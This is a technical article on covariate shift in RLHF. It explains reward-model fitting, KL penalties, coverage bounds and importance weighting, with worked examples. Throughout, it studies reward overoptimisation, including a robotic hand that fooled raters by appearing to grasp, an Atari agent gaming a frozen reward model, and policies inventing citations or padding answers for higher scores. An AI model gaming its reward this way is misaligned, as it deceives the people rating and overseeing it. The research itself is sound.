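# Covariate shift between reward-model training data and policy outputs in RLHF

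## How a reward model comes to score text unlike the text it was trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of human ratings and use its scores in place of further ratings. The rated responses come from one version of the language model, but the reward model then scores responses from later versions, which grow less like the rated ones as training goes on.

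*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, and credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form. By 2023 the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat had all used RLHF. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents the version with one as the standard framework.

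### The training steps

A language model gives some probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call both this distribution and the model itself a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained one policy, InstructGPT, from GPT-3. Contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, meaning the policy whose responses people then rate.

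For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several sampled responses. In the textbook version of this step, the developers sample two responses to a prompt from the reference policy, and a rater picks the better one. Developers chose comparisons over numerical grades because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful in experiments on synthetic tasks (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*).

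The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

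Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Writing $y_w$ for the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, developers fit the reward model by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the rated pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, that pair contributes 0.31 to the average. If it puts the rejected response ahead by 1, the pair contributes 1.31. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, ratings of pairs can only determine differences between scores. The zero point is a convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set theirs so that the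 human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the developers start from the reference policy, sample responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. They repeat this many times, and the policy at any given point is called the current policy, $\pi_\theta$. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million training episodes, each consisting of a prompt and one response, and their summarisation runs relied on 60,000 human-labelled comparisons.

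Developers rarely maximise the raw score. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the current policy's own responses, equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty, so a response that is 100 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy receives a penalty of $4.6\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues say the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and stops it from learning outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. In the work by Ziegler and colleagues on style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because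 the raters judged only its style.

The KL penalty therefore only partly addresses the mismatch. A policy must differ from the reference policy to improve on it, so any useful value of $\beta$ lets the policy's outputs move some distance from the rated ones.

### Where the mismatch enters

The Bradley-Terry loss is an average over responses from the reference policy, whereas policy training maximises an average over responses from the current one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write out the two distributions:

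$$D_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad D_\theta(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of prompts in the rating data, and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts on which the developers run and evaluate the policy. Both the prompt distribution and the policy can differ. The prompts for InstructGPT's reward model included some that the contractors wrote, while the 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning all came from users of OpenAI's interface. This kind of difference in prompts is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. The difference between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ starts at zero and tends to widen as the updates accumulate.

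The gap between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs also widens in a particular direction, because policy training makes responses more common when the reward model rates them highly. Those responses include both good ones and ones that the reward model overrates. Tang and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop in which optimisation amplifies the reward model's error. This differs from the example that Kouw and Loog (2018) use to introduce the general problem in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*. In their example, a hospital installs a new MRI scanner, and software trained on the old scanner's images performs badly on the new ones, but the new scanner doesn't select for images that the software misreads.

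Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the rated data, a reward model fitted to those data will score longer answers higher without limit. Policy training then lengthens the answers past the point where extra length helps, while the score keeps rising. Gao et al. report having seen policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

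The pattern predates RLHF on large language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which researchers trained a new agent against a frozen reward model, which received no further ratings. The agent's average score according to the reward model rose, while its score in the actual game plummeted.

Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with human raters. They trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with the human choices. Researchers call the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls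 overoptimisation. The experiment does not separate the effect of the policy's changing outputs from the effect of flaws that the reward model had at the start. Stiennon and colleagues themselves mention the model's limited capacity and the small number of comparisons it was trained on.

Treating the rated data as coming from a single reference policy is also a simplification. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from supervised policies, but some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and human writers. Such mixtures broaden the rated data, and the current policy's distance from that data then depends on the whole mixture.

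### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs while the rule that links inputs to correct labels stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. Concept shift is a change in the rule itself. It would occur if the program kept receiving photographs but the people who supply the labels started counting wolves as dogs, which would change the correct label for the same picture of a wolf.

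In RLHF, the input is a prompt and the responses to it, and the label is the rating, so the two kinds of shift affect different parts of the data.

| Part of the data | While developers fit the reward model | While they train the policy | A change here is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompts in the rating data | Prompts used for reinforcement learning | Covariate shift |
| Responses to a given prompt | Written by the reference policy | Written by the current policy | Covariate shift |
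| Rating of given responses to a given prompt | The rater's judgment at the time | The judgment the developers now want to predict | Concept shift |

Policy training changes the responses but not how a rater would judge any particular response, so covariate shift is the natural description. Concept shift would need another cause, such as new instructions or a new group of raters. In earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, raters had judged quality differently from how the researchers intended, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Pooling the ratings from both projects could therefore mix two standards of quality.

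A reward model that had captured the rater's rule exactly would score the new responses as accurately as the old ones, so a change of inputs can reduce accuracy only when the model approximates that rule. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as covariate shift affecting a reward model that cannot represent the human rule perfectly. The best approximation on the reference policy's responses then generally differs from the best approximation on the current policy's.

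The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is harder to apply when old and new inputs do not overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then ill-defined, because the old and new rules cannot be compared on the same input. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models avoid this problem in theory because they give every possible response a probability above zero. This allows importance weighting, which reweights old ratings to stand in for new ones. But a finite set of ratings will almost certainly not include a given response that has a minute probability under the reference policy. The rater's rule staying the same for such responses is an assumption, and the old ratings provide little evidence to check it.

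### Fitting error and rater error

Even an unchanging rule can be a bad one. Write $h(x,y)$ for the score that the rater's judgments imply and $q(x,y)$ for the true quality of the response, on the same scale. The gap between the reward model's score and true quality then splits in two:

$$r(x,y) - q(x,y) = \underbrace{r(x,y) - h(x,y)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{h(x,y) - q(x,y)}_{\text{rater error}}$$

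Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but raters prefer A 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference implies that A's score is 1 higher than B's. Only the difference between scores has meaning. If the reward model scores A 3 higher than B, 1 of that difference is rater error and the other 2 are fitting error. A reward model that fit the raters' preferences perfectly would still score A 1 higher.

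Gao and colleagues also distinguish the mismatch between reward model and labels, which they measured, from the mismatch between labels and what people intend, which they did not. Casper and colleagues point out that ratings record what people approve of, and that a policy can win approval without deserving it. They cite a robotic hand that researchers trained with feedback from people watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked like it was reaching for the object. A reward model that matched those ratings exactly would still have rewarded this behavior.

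Rater error, unlike ordinary disagreement between raters, remains however many ratings the developers collect. When Ziegler and colleagues rated sets of four texts themselves, they chose the same one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The Bradley-Terry model represents this disagreement as probabilities, and more ratings make the estimates of those probabilities more precise.

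A mistaken rater is not a case of concept shift either. The people who rated the robotic hand applied the same rule throughout, and that rule was wrong about a kind of behaviour that an untrained hand would seldom show. Policy training can produce such cases without any change in the rater.

### Simulated raters and what each kind of evidence can detect

Measuring either error as a policy changes requires ratings at many points in training, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues add that preference probabilities take many labels to estimate, especially when the effects are small. They therefore used a simulated rater, often called a "gold" reward model, which is a large model whose scores the experiment treats as the truth. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring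 response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. This let them train a policy against a small model and measure the policy's score under the large model at any point.

Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human raters to score positive sentiment. Because they knew its scoring rule, they could calculate the best achievable policy and compare their own with it. Ackermann and colleagues defend using a model in place of human raters by arguing that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating a person. Gao and colleagues warn that results obtained this way may not transfer to real settings, because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

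With a simulated rater, $h$ and $q$ are the same by construction, so rater error is zero and any gap is fitting error. Most mathematical analyses make the same assumption in another form. Tang and colleagues, for instance, measure the reward model against a single target reward, with no separate term for rater error. Analysis can bound fitting error under stated conditions, and simulation can measure it closely, but neither can detect rater error unless the researcher has built it in.

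Studies with human raters can show whether fitting error appears outside the simulation. To detect rater error, they also need a standard other than the original raters' judgment, such as an answer key, the score of a game, or judges with more time or knowledge. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose ratings trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has fitted their judgments. Observing deployed systems can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to test for, including ones that raters had approved. But without both the original ratings and an independent check on quality, it is hard to tell which of the two errors caused a failure.

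## What theory says about reward error after the policy has moved

Developers can check a reward model's accuracy on responses like those it was trained on, but policy training depends on its accuracy on the current policy's responses. Theorists have worked out how far accuracy can fall from the first kind of response to the second when raters make no errors.

### A limit on the error

The reward model overrates a response by $e(x,y) = r(x,y) - q(x,y)$. The current policy's expected score is therefore wrong by the average of $e$ over its own outputs, $\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e]$. The KL penalty doesn't affect this error because it is the same under $r$ and $q$.

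Tang and colleagues limit this average using only quantities measured over the rating data. They start with the density ratio $w(x,y) = D_\theta(x,y)/D_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, which is how many times more often a prompt and response occur now than they did in the rating data. Weighting by $w$ turns an average over the old distribution into an average over the new one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]$$

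By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on the training distribution, or training error for short. The factor before it is the coverage coefficient, $C(\theta)$. Since $w$ averages 1 over the training distribution, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ equals $1 + \mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]$, and statisticians call $\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]$ the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. The bound is therefore

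$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e]\big| \le C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C(\theta) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they diverge. The bound fails if the current policy can produce an output that had zero probability in the rating data, or if $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is infinite.

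The coverage coefficient can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If the prompts have not changed, the KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ over the current policy's responses, whereas $C^2$ is the average of $w$. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1%. That response adds 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to $C^2$, so $C$ is at least 10.

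Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a part for prompts and a part for the policy:

$$C(\theta) \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{pol}}(\theta)$$

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the root mean square of $\rho/\rho_{\text{label}}$, and $C_{\text{pol}}$ is the root mean square of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the prompt where it is largest. If coding questions make up 10% of the rated prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.67. For a policy with $C_{\text{pol}} = 2.83$, the combined limit on reward error is then 4.71 times the training error. Developers can reduce $C_{\text{prompt}}$ by choosing better prompts before training starts, but $C_{\text{pol}}$ changes with every update and so needs a different fix.

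Adding ratings of the current policy's responses quickly shrinks the policy part, $C_{\text{pol}}$. If these ratings make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no response can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common under the current policy as in the data, so $C_{\text{pol}}$ cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. With a 10% share, the limit is about 3.2, however far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend gathering data closer to the policy, although they derive no rule for how many ratings to collect. They also note that developers usually cannot observe the training error in the bound, because they cannot determine $q$ from pairwise ratings.

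### Where a KL penalty sends the policy

The bound holds for any policy, however the developers obtained it. Training with a KL penalty aims at a particular one. For each prompt, define

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition to express $r$ in terms of $\pi_\beta$, and substituting it into the penalised reward, gives an average of

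$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\beta\big)$$

for that prompt. Only the second term depends on the policy being trained, and it is zero when that policy equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best possible policy under the penalty. Researchers call it an exponential tilt of the reference policy. A response that scores 1 higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.25$.

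Suppose that, for a single prompt, the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a detailed answer 9% of the time and an answer with invented citations 1% of the time. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the plain and detailed answers correctly but gives the one with invented citations a 2. The raters in this version make no mistakes, so the error comes entirely from the reward model.

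At $\beta = 0.5$, the three kinds of answer have weights of $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.900$, $0.09 \times e^2 = 0.665$ and $0.01 \times e^4 = 0.546$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger optimisation.

| Policy | Plain | Detailed | Invented citations | Model's score | True quality | Coverage coefficient | Bound on error | Actual error |
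|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.140 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.056 | 2.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 | −0.699 | 8.38 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

The training error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 3^2} = 0.30$ in every row. As $\beta$ falls, the reward model's score keeps rising, while true quality peaks at 0.144 near $\beta = 0.82$ and then drops. By $\beta = 0.5$ the policy is worse than the reference policy, although the reward model's score has risen from 0.11 to 0.83. This overoptimisation occurs even though the reward model is fixed and the raters are perfect. With correct scores for all three answers and the same penalty, the policy would have given detailed answers 42.5% of the time and almost no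 invented citations, with a true quality of 0.42.

The bound comes close to the actual error in the lower rows because the reward model's only mistake is on the answer that policy training makes more common. If the training error of 0.30 came instead from overrating plain answers by 0.32, the actual error under the $\beta = 0.5$ policy would be only 0.13, but the bound would still be 0.85.

### Small training error and large regret

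Developers care less about whether the score is wrong than about how much quality they lose by training on it. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available, here measured by true quality minus the KL penalty. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the reward model's version of that objective, and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises the true version. The reward model ranks $\hat\pi$ at least as high as $\pi^*$, so $\hat\pi$ can be worse only if the model underrates $\pi^*$, overrates $\hat\pi$, or both. Applying the coverage bound to each mistake gives

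$$\text{regret} \le \big(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)\big) \times \text{training error}$$

In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, this limit is 1.31 and the regret is 0.63.

Regret can be large even when the training error is small, because $C(\hat\pi)$ can be enormous. Suppose that, in the same example, the reference policy invents citations only once in a million answers and gives detailed answers almost 10% of the time, and the reward model scores invented citations at 7.5. The training error falls to 0.0085, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy invents citations 67% of the time and has a true quality of −0.52. Its coverage coefficient is 666. Making invented citations even rarer would not remove the problem. The score at which they make up most of the optimal policy's answers grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, while their contribution to the training error shrinks with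 the square root of their probability.

Developers can limit the policy part of the coverage coefficient by limiting the range of the scores. If the scores for a prompt span a range of $\Delta$, the optimal policy cannot make any response more than $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as common as it was under the reference policy, which keeps this part of the coefficient below $e^{\Delta/2\beta}$. For a fixed $\beta$ and a fixed range, a small enough training error therefore guarantees a small loss. Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the penalty $\beta$. With scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$.

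Ackermann and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues (2025) and Song and colleagues (2024) with earlier discussions of the connection between distribution shift and overoptimisation. Song and colleagues' paper, *The Importance of Online Data*, studies training on preferences in terms of coverage.

### What unlimited ratings would fix

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, with unlimited data, covariate shift biases an ordinary unweighted fit only if the model class, the set of rules the model can express, leaves out the true rule. Collecting more ratings of the same kind can therefore correct a bad fit if the model class includes the true rule.

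Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument that the true rule remains the best predictor when the mix of inputs changes. For any single input, the true rule predicts the labels at least as well, on average, as any other rule, so it also has the lowest average loss over any mixture of inputs, old or new. For a reward model, the input is a pair of responses, and the argument applies to the Bradley-Terry loss if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the model class contains the true rule, training on enough old pairs will find it, and the same rule will be best on the new pairs.

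The argument fails when the model class does not contain the true rule, because the best fit then depends on which inputs are common. For example, suppose that true quality is $q(\ell) = \ell - \ell^2/4$, where $\ell$ is answer length, scaled so that the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality then rises with length up to $\ell = 2$ and falls after that. Suppose also that the reward model is a straight line fitted by least squares to unlimited, noise-free scores of the reference policy's answers. The best line has a slope of 1, so the model rewards every increase in length.

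Tilting the reference policy by this score shifts its mean length to $1/\beta$ and leaves the variance unchanged. At $\beta = 0.5$ the mean length is 2, and average true quality has risen from −0.25 to 0.75. At $\beta = 0.25$ the mean length is 4 and average true quality is back to −0.25, but the model's average score has risen from −0.25 to 3.75. The best linear fit to true quality on this policy's answers has a slope of −1, which a linear model trained only on the reference policy's answers would not learn, however many ratings it had.

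The coverage bound is also very loose in this example. At $\beta = 0.25$, the coverage coefficient is about 2,980 and the training error is 0.35, so the bound is about 1,050, while the actual error is 4.

Ackermann and colleagues base their account of overoptimisation on Shimodaira's condition. They conclude that, because the reward model cannot capture the human rule exactly, the standard procedure estimates the wrong reward-model parameters after the first policy update. It may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited ratings and training. They show that a gap exists, but its size depends on how far the reward model's best approximation is from the human rule.

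### What limited ratings leave uncertain

With a finite number of ratings, thin coverage makes reward estimates imprecise even when the model class contains the true rule. In the three-answer example, about 162 of 1,000 pairs of answers from the reference policy compare a detailed answer with a plain one, but only about 18 compare an invented-citation answer with a plain one. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, those direct comparisons estimate the score of detailed answers with a standard error of about 0.18, and that of invented-citation answers with a standard error of about 0.53.

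Errors of this sort average out over a random selection of responses, but policy training doesn't select at random. If there were 100 rare kinds of answer, each with an independent standard error of 0.53, chance alone would lead the reward model to overrate one of them by about 1.3, and training would then favour that one.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this problem for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. It shows that, with high probability, the true weights lie in a region around the fitted ones whose radius shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. The region is wider in directions where the features of the rated pairs differ less.

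Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, judges each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the region would give it. In the three-answer example, subtracting two standard errors would lower the score of invented citations by about 1.1 and the score of detailed answers by only 0.35. Pessimism also improves the guarantee, because it makes the estimate for $\hat\pi$ very unlikely to exceed the true value. The remaining risk is underrating $\pi^*$, so only the coverage of the best policy matters. In the example at $\beta = 0.5$, the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$ is 1.54, compared with 2.83 for the policy that exploits the error.

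Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by features instead of by the probability of whole responses. Their coefficient is

$$\Big\|(\Sigma_D + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\Big\|$$

where $\Sigma_D$ records how much the rated pairs differ along each feature, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable, and $v$ is any fixed reference vector. Only differences in score affect the policy, so the choice of $v$ is free, although a poor choice can make the coefficient larger. With this measure, a response that nobody has ever sampled can still be well covered if the rated pairs vary in the features it has. A long, polite answer may be new to the reward model, but ratings of long answers and of polite answers together tell it what to expect. The gain depends on knowing the right features beforehand and on the score being linear in them.

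### Reward models that must learn their own features

A neural reward model has to find its features during training. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study how the exponential tilt affects that search. In their model an input is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, standing in for a prompt and response together. The true reward depends on just one hidden direction in that space:

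$$r^*(x) = \sigma^*(\langle \theta^*, x \rangle)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the hidden direction, and $\sigma^*$ is a polynomial with an upper limit. The length example above has this form if length is that direction. A two-layer network must first learn $\theta^*$ and then the shape of $\sigma^*$ along it.

During the first stage, Higuchi and colleagues give a rated example with label $y$ a weight of $e^{y/\beta_1}$, so that high-reward inputs count for more, as they will after the policy has tilted toward them. They prove that a constant fraction of the network's neurons learn the hidden direction if $\beta_1$ is above a threshold that doesn't grow with $d$. A $\beta_1$ below the threshold could concentrate the updates on a few misleading high-reward samples. A very high $\beta_1$ makes the weights nearly equal and weakens the signal.

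The number of samples needed depends on how weak the direction's signal is in the labels. Higuchi and colleagues measure this with the generative exponent, $p$, the lowest degree of polynomial pattern that transforming the labels can reveal. The network needs about $d^{\max(p-1,\,1)}$ samples to begin finding the direction, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of $\beta_1$. That is proportional to $d$ when $p$ is 1 or 2, and to $d^2$ when $p$ is 3. So a network that can express the true reward can still fail to learn it if there is too little data.

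Once the network has found the direction, developers can use a different value, $\beta_2$, to control how strongly the final policy concentrates on high scores. Lowering $\beta_2$ brings the policy closer to the best responses but also magnifies the remaining errors in the fit. In the analysis, a range of values balances these effects, and that range shrinks when developers compute the weights from an imperfect reward model instead of the labels. These results were derived for normally distributed inputs with numerical labels, so they describe a mechanism but don't provide numerical estimates for language models trained on comparisons.

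Both of Shimodaira's cases apply to neural reward models. A finite network that gives each response a single score almost certainly cannot reproduce people's judgments exactly. But large networks are flexible, and the rating sets described earlier held only tens of thousands of comparisons, which is very few for the variety of text a policy can produce. The shortage of relevant ratings is probably the larger problem for responses that the reference policy almost never wrote. This affects the choice of remedy, because reweighting old ratings can correct a compromise that suits the wrong policy but cannot supply judgments that raters never made.

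### Reward errors that do little harm

The coverage bound allows for the worst case in where the reward model's errors lie, and it treats overrating and underrating the same. Suppose the reward model in the three-answer example scored invented citations at −5 instead of −1. Its training error would be 0.40, higher than the 0.30 of the model that overrated them. Yet at $\beta = 0.5$ its optimal policy would have a true quality of 0.42, far better than the overrating model's policy and almost exactly what perfect scores would give.

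Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the usual method for training language models with reinforcement learning. They follow the path that training takes, where the coverage bound considers only the policy at a given point. For tractability they study a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. In the simplest version, the logit of a response (its log-probability before normalisation) changes at the rate

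$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average score. A response gains only if it scores above average, and common responses gain faster than rare ones.

Errors on responses that score below the starting average are usually harmless under this rule, because training makes those responses less likely anyway. The exception is a response that is actually the best available. In the example, the score of −5 is a harmless error because it is below the starting average of 0.04.

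The rule also explains why errors on very rare responses can take a long time to matter. When the reward model scores invented citations at 2, the starting average is 0.11. The logit for detailed answers begins to rise at a rate of 0.080 and the one for invented citations at only 0.019, so in this simplified setting the policy improves at first. Shang and colleagues turn the idea into a guarantee by comparing training on the true reward with training on a reward that is wrong only for some set of responses. Up to training time $T$, the probabilities that the two resulting policies give to any set of responses differ by at most $\epsilon$ if the starting probability of the affected responses is no more than

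$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta_e\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the largest error and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\Delta_e = 3$ and $B = 1$, the affected responses must start with a probability below about 1.5 in a million for $T = 1$, and below about 7 in 100 billion for $T = 2$.

This result is compatible with the earlier one-in-a-million example, in which the optimal policy mostly invented citations. That example describes the policy at the optimum of training, whereas Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers only a limited period before it. A developer who stops early may therefore never encounter the error, but the guarantee no longer applies if they train for longer or make rare responses more common.

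Some reward errors can speed up training. Suppose a mediocre response is much more common than the best one at the start of training. Policy-gradient training raises the mediocre response's probability first, and once the policy gives it almost all the probability, the updates become so small that progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that wrongly giving the mediocre response the minimum score can avoid an arbitrarily long delay. If the best response starts with probability $p$, reaching it takes time at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most of order $p^{-1}$ with the mediocre response marked down. The time saved grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it reaches 10 only when $p$ is $10^{-13}$. For the same reason, moderately overrating a common bad response is harmful, because the policy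 can stall on that response even if the reward model still ranks the best one first.

They looked for this stalling in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by training it to follow two instructions at once. When the model initially obeyed one instruction much more often than the other, giving it half the reward for obeying just one could lead it to learn only the easier instruction. Rewarding it only for obeying both could get it to learn both. But in other cases with unequal starting rates, the model learned both instructions quickly with the half reward and failed without it.

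Their larger test concerns the usual measure of a reward model, ranking accuracy, which is the share of comparisons where the model puts the preferred response first. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the simulated rater. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with an adjusted version that does not count a misranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version was usually better at predicting which reward models would produce good policies, but its correlation with the improvement in the simulated rater's score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons between responses the policy rarely writes did not consistently help, so errors on rare responses are probably not the main reason ranking accuracy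 predicts so poorly.

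## Reweighting old ratings to match the current policy

Developers who cannot afford new ratings can use importance weighting. When they refit the reward model, they give more weight to rated pairs that the current policy is likely to produce and less to pairs it no longer produces. Ackermann and colleagues use this approach in their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling.

### The weighted loss

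The probability that the rating data contain a particular prompt, pair of responses and choice between them is

$$\rho(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

If raters had judged pairs from the current policy instead, the same expression would hold with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the weight of the pair:

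$$W(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weight is the product of the two responses' density ratios. The prompt's probability cancels because the prompts are the same. The rater's preference probability cancels because covariate shift leaves the rater's rule unchanged, so any mistakes in that rule stay in the weighted data. The weighted loss is

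$$L_W(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[W\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This weighted loss, averaged over pairs from the reference policy, equals the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from the current policy. Computing it requires no new responses or ratings, only the probability that each policy gives to each rated response. To get the reference policy's probability, developers must know which model wrote the response, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. If the rating data were pooled from several models, developers would need the probability under the whole mixture.

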